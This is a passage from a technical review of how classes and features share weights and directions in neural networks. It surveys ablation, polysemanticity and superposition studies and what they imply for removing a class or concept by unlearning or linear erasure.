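where *n* is the number of weights, *s*_i(*c*) is the score of weight *i* for class *c*, and *s̄*_i is that weight's average score over all the classes in the previous pass through the data. The term penalises a class for preferring different weights from the others, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Kingetsu and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with masks that each kept 10% of the weights. Together, the masks for two digits covered 17.5% of the weights without the extra term and 12.2% with it. They would have covered 20% if they shared no weights, so they shared 2.5% of the network's weights in the first case and 7.8% in the second. The Jaccard overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.64, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

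On this easy task, the modules averaged just over 99% accuracy with a mild penalty (α = 0.05 or 0.1), slightly better than without it. On colour photographs, in larger networks, the penalty at α = 1 again made the combined modules smaller but didn't reliably preserve their accuracy, so there was less freedom to choose smaller modules.

The digits and the network's weights were the same with and without the penalty, so the jump from 0.14 to 0.64 comes from how the researchers chose the masks, not from how the trained network treats the digits. No unique set of weights recognises a class. If a network has two fur detectors and either one is enough, a search can assign the same detector to cat and dog or a different one to each, and both pairs of modules will work. At the extreme, the whole network is a valid module for every class, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 1. The new output layers add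 more freedom, because they can produce different answers from the same remaining weights.

The lowest overlap at which both modules still work is more informative than the overlap of the masks a search happens to return, because it would show how much sharing the classes can't avoid. We still wouldn't know how hard it is to remove a class, because a module can leave out duplicate parts of the network that would also have to be removed.

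### Neurons that respond to a class and neurons it needs

Pan and Rajan's method keeps neurons that are active, and many overlap measurements in language models also rely on activity. But a network may not need the neurons that respond to a class in order to recognize it. Several studies in 2018 tested this by ablating one neuron or channel at a time (a channel is the grid of activations that one kernel produces).

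*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared each channel's class selectivity (how much more it responds to one class than to the rest) with how much ablating the channel changed the network's loss. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to change the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated.

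Overall loss can hide what happens to single classes, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that ablating one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that it often seriously reduces accuracy on a few classes. Selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found a weaker link. When it measured a unit's importance by the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, the correlation with selectivity was significant, but its magnitude was only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

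*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out in a review of this work that removing a unit can hurt a class other than the one the unit responds to. Some classes can also improve enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. This resembles the small gain in accuracy on the remaining classes from suppressing a label.

These results show that two classes can activate the same units without both depending on them. Overlap in activity is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of removing a class than overlap in ablation effects. Units that seem unimportant may still contribute, because ablating one unit at a time doesn't reveal its contribution if another unit can replace it.

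### One shared concept or two unrelated ones

When classes depend on the same channel, it may represent a concept they share, such as fur for two breeds of dog, or it may be polysemantic and represent a different concept for each class. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, devised a test that distinguishes these cases by examining the preceding layer.

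Hesse and colleagues looked for polysemantic channels, which detect different things in different classes, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a larger relative of ResNet-18. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class's score in more than 75% of the class's training pictures. For each channel relevant to two classes, they measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to it. This contribution is the earlier channel's activation multiplied by the slope of the later channel with respect to that activation. Averaging the contributions over all the pictures of a class gives one list of numbers per class. The two lists should be similar if the channel detects the same thing in both classes, so they called a channel polysemantic when the cosine similarity between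 its lists was below 0.5.

Channel 1660, for example, is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two lists have a cosine of 0.47, just under the threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose that threshold by hand, but they checked it against WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that almost all the pairs of classes below it were far apart in meaning.

They then split each polysemantic channel in two. One new channel loses the incoming connections that mainly serve the second class, and the other loses those that mainly serve the first. A third channel subtracts whatever the first two both count, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the channels they split, the first new channel reached 114% of the original activation on pictures of the first class and −9% on pictures of the second. The other reached −21% on the first class and 125% on the second.

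Channel 1660 would count as shared between clocks and cauliflowers in a mask made of whole channels, but a mask made of individual weights could show much less sharing, because the two classes reach the channel largely through different connections. This makes removal more promising for polysemantic channels than for shared fur detectors. One could weaken the cauliflower signal by cutting the connections that carry it, while leaving most of the clock's in place. Two dog breeds that use the same channel through the same connections can't be separated this way.

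The test examines one channel at a time, so it doesn't cover concepts spread over many channels. It also relies on class labels, and a concept in an early layer, such as a curved edge, may not correspond to any class.

### Topics in language models

In language models, the counterpart of a class is usually a topic or a type of text. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured overlap in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each class of text, they selected the 30% of neurons with the strongest activations and compared the selections. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the overlap was above 60%.

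Chance would give 30% if the measured overlap is the share of one selection that is also in the other, or 18% if it is a Jaccard overlap. The measured value is at least twice chance in either case.

But random selection is a weak baseline. Some neurons may have large activations whatever the text, which would put them near the top of both lists. Positive and negative reviews also share a subject and many words. The overlap between two random halves of the positive reviews would be a stronger baseline. Without it, the 60% overlap could arise because the model treats praise and complaint alike, or only because both are film reviews.

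Haider and colleagues also zeroed the selected neurons, which were the top 50% in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and larger model. On DBPedia-14, which has fourteen categories of encyclopedia article, GPT-2 lost 81.0 percentage points of accuracy on the target category and 15.4 on the others. Llama lost 99.2 points on the target and 91.2 on the others, so zeroing its neurons hurt the other categories almost as much as the target.

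They then zeroed the same neurons only when the activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target category. GPT-2 still lost 78.2 points on the target, but its drop on the other categories shrank from 15.4 points to 1.5. In Llama, the drop on the other categories shrank to 66.3 points, which is still severe. This method has to check each activation while the model runs, so it isn't a weight edit. But the lists of neurons overlapped just as much in both experiments, and the damage to GPT-2's other categories was about ten times smaller in the second.

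### The same word in two topics

Some overlap between topics may come from shared vocabulary. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the effect of words from the effect of meanings. They took 407 English words with at least two distinct senses, such as "bank", and compared a model's activations at those words across pairs of sentences. The pairs were of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
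|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations overlapped more for two senses of the same word, such as "bank", than for synonyms. If neurons mainly represented meanings, synonyms should overlap more. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active neurons was also higher for the same word with different meanings.

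Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different).

Suppose sharing a word adds *a* to the overlap, sharing a meaning adds *b*, and the two effects add up. Then R = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), and the fraction of the total due to the word, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so under this assumption the word accounts for about 87% of the extra overlap in the first layer and about 65% in the last.

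Ablation shows that the shared neurons contribute little to meaning. The researchers sorted GPT-2's neurons into those that respond much more strongly to one sense of a word and those that respond about equally to both. Fewer than 1% were in the first group. They then ablated 142 neurons at a time by replacing their activations with average values, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Ablating neurons that respond more to the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons that respond more to the first sense raised it by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons that respond about equally to both changed it by 0.17 or less on either set of sentences.

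These experiments compare senses of words, not topics, but the same effect probably inflates overlap between topics that share a vocabulary, such as the two kinds of film review. The same neurons do fire for both topics, but this doesn't show that the model uses one neuron for two unrelated concepts. This overlap also gives little reason to expect trouble under the retraining standard, because a model retrained without any texts about finance would still be trained on "bank" in texts about rivers and would probably still have neurons for the word.

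### Specialised neurons and their baseline

A better way to find a topic's neurons is to discount those that are active for everything. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) did this by comparing each neuron's average activity on one topic with its activity on a broad reference collection. They then ablated enough of the most topic-specific neurons to reduce accuracy on the topic by a chosen amount. On average, this took 12.5% of the neurons they studied in ViT, an image classifier, and 3.4% in Mistral 7B, a language model. For ViT, the topics were 20 groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, such as fish or insects.

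Pochinkov and colleagues measured overlap as the share of one class's neurons that were also selected for another class. If neurons were selected at random, this share would on average equal the fraction of all neurons in the second selection, or about 12.5% in ViT. They also repeated the whole procedure on networks with random weights, which is a better baseline. Overlaps in these untrained networks followed a similar pattern to those in the trained networks but differed in size.

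An untrained network has not been trained on fish or insects, so this part of the overlap can't come from shared knowledge. The researchers take it as weak support for the idea that useful subnetworks exist before training. A simpler explanation is that pictures with similar colours and textures activate many of the same neurons even when the weights are random. The excess over an untrained network is therefore a better estimate of learned sharing than the excess over random masks, though using only one random network per model makes that estimate uncertain.

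Training brought overlaps more in line with how related the classes seem. The most extreme overlaps shrank, roughly in proportion to how different the classes seem. Some related classes that had overlapped little before training, such as the two groups of vehicles, overlapped much more afterwards. In Mistral, overlaps fell overall, but those between related collections, such as medical abstracts and medical articles, stayed the same or increased.

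Ablating the neurons for one topic often hurt performance on related topics too. In Mistral, removing the neurons for medical articles lowered scores on exam questions in anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge. Removing class A could hurt class B more than removing B hurt A. Jaccard overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Oddly, ablating the neurons for philosophy papers hurt performance on European Parliament proceedings more than ablating the neurons selected for those proceedings, and ablating the neurons for computer code *raised* one algebra score to 118% of its original level.

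The specialised neurons also tended to cluster. Pochinkov and colleagues split each layer into equal-sized groups of neurons with similar incoming weights, using 96 groups per layer in ViT and 128 in Mistral. A topic's neurons were concentrated in fewer of these groups than in the untrained networks, most clearly in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. So there is only partial physical separation between topics in ordinary networks.

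### Skills without a location

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted to keep one skill and prune everything else, which should be easy if each skill has its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues first experimented with an artificial task whose structure was known. Each input is a string of bits. Some of these, the control bits, select one or more groups of the remaining bits, and the correct answer depends on whether the selected groups contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks were trained on two families of these problems, each with three simple problems and one that combined them. No two groups shared any bits, so a network could solve one family without reusing the computations it learned for the other.

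They ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one affected the first family's combined problem, then pruned as many of the lowest-ranked neurons as they could while a short period of retraining still restored performance on that problem. Some performance on the second family's combined problem was often recoverable at that point too, because the neurons that the first family needed were also used by the second.

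How much they carried depended on the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. In some runs, pruning for one family removed the other beyond recovery. The problems and training method were the same in every run, so the two skills alone didn't determine this entanglement. The first skill didn't depend on it either. Michaud and colleagues trained an entangled network further on the first family's combined problem, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. The network then kept the first skill after much heavier pruning, and the second couldn't be recovered however much they pruned.

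Next they pruned neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. They scored each neuron with a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing it, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. After moderate retraining on Python, the pruned model did no better than one with neurons removed at random. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons and the scores had identified it, sparing those neurons should have given a lasting advantage.

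This result is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The scores correlated only moderately with the true ablation effects. Retraining may also have rebuilt what random pruning destroyed, and the researchers didn't measure what happened to the model's other abilities. The result also doesn't contradict the specialised neurons in Mistral. Pochinkov and colleagues looked for neurons that are *more* active for a topic than for text in general, and measured the damage without retraining. A few per cent of a model's neurons can be specialised for Python in this sense while the model still relies mostly on general ones to predict code.

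### Where the measurements agree

No study found two classes with fully separate parts in an ordinarily trained network. Where the chance level is known, measured overlap is usually above it: 0.58 against 0.40 expected by chance for CNNSplitter's modules, 0.14 against 0.05 for the digit masks without a penalty, and at least double the chance level for film reviews in GPT-2. However, the masks were never identical. The evidence from both images and text suggests that related classes share the most, and a retrained model would have at least some of that sharing too.

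The studies also suggest that the overlap between two classes depends on how it is measured and on the training run. A penalty term more than quadrupled the overlap without any change to the network's weights, and a new random seed could change how entangled two skills were. A statement such as "cats and trucks share 70% of their weights" therefore means little without the size of the masks, the method used to select them and a baseline. Even then, it describes only one network, and another trained on the same pictures might have more or less overlap.

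## Why features share directions, and what removing one costs

The overlap between two classes can change from one training run to the next, even when the classes are unrelated. Researchers have studied why unrelated features overlap by building networks small enough to examine every feature's direction. These networks also show how removing one feature harms another that depends on nearly the same direction.

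### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The input *x* has *n* numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

*h* = W*x*, output = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + b) = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + b).

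Here *h* is a list of only *m* activations, with *m* smaller than *n*, and ReLU is the usual operation that sets negative values to zero. Column *i* of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that same direction and adds a bias. Before the bias and the ReLU, this gives

‖W_i‖²*x*_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j)*x*_j.

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to W_i. Since *m* dimensions allow at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, a network that represents more than *m* features can't avoid some interference.

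Without the ReLU, the training loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j · W_i)²,

where I_i is the importance that the researchers give to feature *i*. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than *m* features never pays, so the network keeps the *m* most important ones and drops the rest.

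The ReLU changes the second sum. If a single feature *i* is active at full strength, the interference penalty becomes

Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

When two directions are more than 90° apart, their dot product is negative, so a ReLU with zero bias removes the interference completely. A negative bias also removes small positive interference. The remaining harm comes mostly from inputs in which several features are active at once, and such inputs become less common as features become rarer.

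Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with five features and two activations. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. As features gradually become rarer, the best arrangement switches abruptly from ignoring a feature to overlapping it with another.

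### The antipodal pair

The simplest case of superposition has two features, A and B, and one activation. Their directions are +1 and −1, so *h* = *x*_A − *x*_B.

```
     B                           A
     <-------------+------------->
    -1             0            +1
```

The network reads A as ReLU(*h*) and B as ReLU(−*h*):

| Present in the input | *h* | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
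| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with giving the whole activation to A and never reporting B. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected total squared error is 2*p*² when A and B share the activation and *p* when A has it alone. With *p* = 0.1, these errors are 0.02 and 0.1. Sharing gives the lower error whenever *p* is below ½.

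A linear readout does much worse. However rare the features are, the best linear prediction of A from *h* explains only half of A's variance, because it can't discard negative values. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

A lack of space alone doesn't force two features to overlap this strongly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m* for the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions. For 5,000 features in the 512 activations of ResNet-18's last layer, the average squared cosine must therefore be at least 0.0018, or a cosine of about 0.04. This only requires each feature to overlap very slightly with thousands of others.

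Features that rarely occur together can overlap more. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure of interference that is zero when two features never occur together, whatever the angle between them. In a similar small network, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found that A and B had nearly opposite directions in 13 of 240 training runs when they occurred independently. When they prevented A and B from occurring together, the number rose to 116 of 240. This also made both features slightly rarer, so the increase isn't purely due to keeping them from occurring together.

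Removing one feature can destroy another even when the two interfere little in normal use. If A and B never occur together, the antipodal pair makes no errors, but erasing its single axis removes both features. Features that exclude each other, as the labels in CIFAR-10 do, may be the most likely to share an axis in this way.

### Overlap for other reasons

Features can also overlap because it is useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so when "December" appeared, the output for "Christmas" rose. This interference improves the reconstruction, so the ReLU doesn't need to remove it. The directions for the twelve months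 formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they go with.

The number of activations available affects which kind of overlap appears. Prieto and colleagues created twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than six activations, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. On the text data, related words also clustered more when training penalised large weights, because useful overlap needs less total weight than filtering does.

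For unlearning, the reason for an overlap matters as much as its size. If two breeds of dog overlap because both have fur, the overlap is useful, and the retraining standard gives no reason to remove it. But if digital clocks and cauliflowers overlap only because the network is short of space, a model retrained without cauliflowers wouldn't have that overlap, so an unlearning method would have to separate the two.

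Some sharing arises by chance rather than from either of the causes above. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has more than enough neurons for all its features. The random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Both regularisation (a penalty on weights or activations) and noise in the neurons can have this effect. This may help explain why a new random seed changed how entangled two unrelated skills were in Michaud and colleagues' networks.

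Neurons can be polysemantic without overlapping directions, as in the toy network with perpendicular cat and truck directions. Shi and colleagues describe such cases as a rotation of a network with one feature per neuron. They therefore define superposition by the angles between directions, not by what neurons respond to.

### The cost of removing a direction

Suppose A and B have directions *u* and *v*, both of length 1, with cosine *u* · *v* = ρ. The simplest way to remove B is to project it out, which means subtracting from the activations their component along *v*:

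P*h* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.

This turns *v* into zero. It also turns *u* into *u* − ρ*v*, whose squared length is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

A keeps 75% of its squared length at ρ = 0.5, 19% at ρ = 0.9, and none at ρ = 1. The sign of ρ makes no difference, so A also keeps none in an antipodal pair, where ρ = −1.

A projection isn't the only linear map that removes B. An oblique map can also keep A exactly as it was, at a price that Samanta and colleagues derive. Split A's direction into a part along B and a part perpendicular to it:

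*u* = ρ*v* + √(1 − ρ²) *s*,

where *s* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *v*. We want P*v* = 0 and P*u* = *u*. Applying P to both sides gives *u* = √(1 − ρ²) P*s*, so

P*s* = *u*/√(1 − ρ²).

The map must therefore stretch *s* by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). This is the smallest maximum stretch possible for a linear map that meets both conditions.

| Cosine ρ | A's squared length left after projection | Least amplification needed to keep A exactly |
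|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 99.8% | 1.001 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

At ρ = 1 the two conditions contradict each other, because *u* and *v* are the same direction and the map would have to both keep and delete it.

Amplification can also do damage. Suppose B has the direction *v* = (1, 0) and A has the direction *u* = (0.9, 0.436), so their cosine is 0.9. The map that removes B and keeps A turns (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (2.065*h*₂, *h*₂). If a third feature C has the direction (0, 1), the map sends it to (2.065, 1). Its dot product with A's direction rises from 0.44 to 2.3, so a small amount of C now looks like a strong A. The map also amplifies noise along C's direction.

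Samanta and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect removal. Let δ be the allowed change in A's direction, ε the length of B that may remain, and K the largest allowed amplification. Then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

If ρ = 0.9 and the map amplifies nothing (K = 1), the right-hand side is 0.56. A linear map that keeps A intact must then leave at least 63% of B's length, and one that removes B completely must change A by at least 0.56. At |ρ| = 1, amplification no longer helps, and δ + ε must be at least 1.

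### More than two features

The bound for two features can make removal look easier than it is when there are more features. Shi and colleagues describe three features, A, B and C, in a plane at 120° to each other, whose directions add up to zero. B's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so a linear map that keeps both A and C must also keep B. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so the two-feature bound gives an amplification of only 1.15 for keeping A while removing B.

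The same problem usually arises in superposition. When a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, the retained features will usually span the whole space. A linear map that leaves all of them unchanged therefore leaves every vector unchanged, including the feature it should remove.

This rules out perfect removal by a linear map, but the damage may still be small. If 5,000 features overlap as evenly as possible in 512 dimensions, projecting out one removes about 0.2% of the squared length of each of the others. The damage is severe when a few retained features lie close to the forget feature's axis. Whether this happens depends on the geometry of the particular network, which can't be determined by counting shared weights.

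### Erasing what a linear classifier can find

In a trained network, researchers usually don't know the true feature directions, so they have to define removal by what a classifier can detect. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) count a concept as removed when no linear classifier can predict it better with the activations than without them. They prove that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. For gender, texts about men and texts about women would need the same average activations. Equivalently, no activation has any covariance with the concept, meaning that none tends to rise or fall with it.

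Many linear maps satisfy this condition. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that vary with the concept, and finally undoes the rescaling. The resulting projection is generally oblique, because an orthogonal projection can move the activations further than necessary.

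But a small average change can still damage a particular retained feature. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that the map must leave the activations' covariance with a chosen task exactly unchanged. Its method, SPLICE, requires that the concept and the task share no direction after the rescaling. This requirement corresponds to |ρ| < 1 in the two-feature case.

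SPLICE was tested on language models to see if it could remove stereotypes about occupations, such as plumbers being men, while keeping facts, such as waitresses being women. For both the stereotypes and the facts, the measure was how much a one-unit rise in a word's male score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model and method | Stereotype | Fact |
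|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did, but it strengthened the effect in Llama 2 7B and weakened it in Llama 3 8B. So an edit can preserve a covariance exactly and still change the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers and can distort the activations.

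They also prove that the choice between these maps often doesn't matter if the next layer can be refitted. Linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make identical predictions from the outputs of two projections that delete the same directions. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the ordinary projection shrinks A to 44% of its length, and a refitted classifier can compensate with weights 2.3 times as large. This moves the amplification, and its effect on noise, into the next layer.

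These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can remain when no classifier of any kind can detect the concept. Its method requires the distribution of the activations, which is hard to estimate from little data.

### Hidden, not deleted

Samanta and colleagues compared erasing a direction with suppressing an output, in a network where they knew every feature's contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four activations. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. Unlike the network of Elhage and colleagues, it has separate weights for encoding the features and for reading them out:

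*h* = E*x*, output = ReLU(U*h* + b).

The researchers gave A and B exactly opposite directions in E and held E fixed while training the readout. Then they tried several ways to remove B. They scored detection of B by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the output for B is higher on a random input with B than on a random input without it, with ties counting half.

| Treatment | Detection of B | Error on A | Average error on all 15 retained features |
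|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Projecting out B's direction more than doubled the error on A, leaving it higher than the roughly 0.041 the network would have had by always outputting zero for A. Error also rose on the other 14 retained features, which together account for almost two thirds of the total increase. This fits the argument that in superposition the damage extends beyond one partner.

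Training B's output towards zero left A unchanged. This was bound to happen, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge, because E was fixed and each output has its own weights and bias, so changing B's can't affect A. The experiment tests whether B is still there.

In 100 such networks, the researchers reset only B's bias to its value from before suppression. Average detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold chosen to give about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The suppressed score had still been rising when B was present, but the bias had pushed it below zero, where the ReLU removed the difference by outputting zero for every value.

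The recovery was only partial. In a smaller set of 30 networks, restoring the bias brought detection to 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression. Also restoring B's readout weights recovered the original output exactly. No readout, including the original, can get B right for every input, because an input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same effect on *h* as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

A larger output isn't enough to show recovery. When the researchers replaced the ReLU for B with an absolute value, B's output grew, but detection was only 0.159, far worse than guessing. Inputs with A alone pushed B's score further below zero than inputs with B alone did, so after the change B's output was larger for A alone than for B alone.

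Restoring the bias also worked about as well (0.811) when A and B had perpendicular directions, so recovery didn't depend on a shared direction. Sharing a direction determines how much erasing B damages A, but suppressing an output can leave a feature recoverable either way.

### When the encoder can change

The method needs a saved copy of the old bias, and it works best when the rest of the network stays fixed. In networks with an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the readout, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In 30 networks that had learned their own directions, restoring it raised detection from 0.540 to 0.658. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, suppression made the output small, but the output still detected B as well as before (0.851), so there was nothing to restore.

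The largest change came when E trained along with the readout during suppression. B's direction shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Removing B this way did no damage to the retained features on average. Their average error fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152, though most of that improvement came from letting E train, since the error also fell to 0.0165 when E trained without suppression.

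Samanta and colleagues then separated the causes. Starting from networks with B's output already suppressed, they let E train under different conditions:

| Further training | Length of B's direction afterwards | Linear probe for B | Tree-based probe for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, inputs may contain B | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, inputs never contain B | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
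| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, even with no loss on B's own output. B occurred independently of the other features, so it was no help in predicting them and only disturbed their outputs. The researchers show that if the readout is linear and stays fixed, B's contribution *v* adds

(σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀH*v*

to the average error on the retained features. Here σ² is the variance of B, *n* is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent reduces this error by shrinking *v*. If B were correlated with a retained feature, as "December" is with "Christmas", part of *v* would help and might survive.

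B was weaker but still detectable. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, scored 0.718 even after the direction had almost vanished. Adding a small amount of noise to the activations reduced the score to 0.506, so what remained of B was fragile.

The row in which inputs never contain B is closest to common practice. Unlearning methods often repair a network by training it further on the retained data, which contains no examples of the forget class. In this small network, B's encoder weights receive no gradient from this training, so B's direction stays at full length. In a larger network, the forget class shares weights with the retained classes, so its representation could drift, but nothing in the retained data would specifically push the network to discard it.

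### Logical clauses

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied removal in another kind of network whose workings they could read. They trained networks with two layers of weights to recognise logical formulas such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each set of inputs that must all be on is a clause, and stands for one concept. The clauses are directly visible in the first layer's weights, because some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of one or more clauses. Other neurons suppress false positives.

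The researchers removed a clause in three ways, each tuned so that the network stopped recognising that clause but still recognised the others. Gradient ascent reverses training on examples of the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to copy the original network on data without the target clause.

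They then trained each edited network further, for at most 60 steps, and counted the steps until it recognised 80% of the examples of the removed clause. These are the median counts for the runs that got there:

| Method | Trained on the target clause | Trained on the other clauses | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 |
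| Distillation | 17 | all failed | all failed |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the removed clause often came back even when the new training data didn't contain it. This was possible because the edits had barely changed the structure that encoded the clause. The cosine distance between the original and edited weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. After distillation, the distance was about 1, as expected for a network that started from new random weights.

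Kodama and colleagues also compared the weight changes during recovery with those during removal. After removal with the task-vector method, almost all the movement during recovery lay along the same line as the original edit. They conclude that further training reverses the removal rather than just disturbing it at random. Their measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line, but the return of the clause suggests the weights moved back. The pattern after gradient ascent was similar but less consistent.

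Sharing inputs made the removed clause easier to restore. When the target clause shared some inputs with other clauses, training on those others restored it in 83% of runs after gradient ascent, up from 46% without sharing, and in every run after the task-vector method. Shared structure can therefore undermine removal even without collateral damage, because training on the retained concepts also rebuilds part of the forgotten one.

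The distilled networks didn't relearn the clause within 60 steps, even when the training data included it among the others. This result is harder to interpret. Their new structure may have had no convenient place for another clause, in which case slow relearning isn't purely a measure of how little knowledge remains. Kodama and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

### Avoiding the choice

The choice between damaging A and leaving some of B applies to linear edits of a fixed representation. For an antipodal pair, a nonlinear edit avoids most of this tradeoff. Replacing *h* = *x*_A − *x*_B with max(*h*, 0) leaves the output for A unchanged on every input, since the ReLU for A already discards negative values. An input with B alone now produces zero, the same as an empty input. B still has an effect when A is also present, because it lowers the value for A.

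This works because the two features are on opposite sides of zero. It doesn't help if they point the same way, although if their directions were identical, the layer couldn't have distinguished A from B at all. The hard case is two features that point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9 for example, but that the network can still distinguish. Even for an antipodal pair, changing weights alone may not be enough, because the edit adds an operation that may not exist at that point in the network. In a real layer, thousands of other features may also contribute to the same axis.

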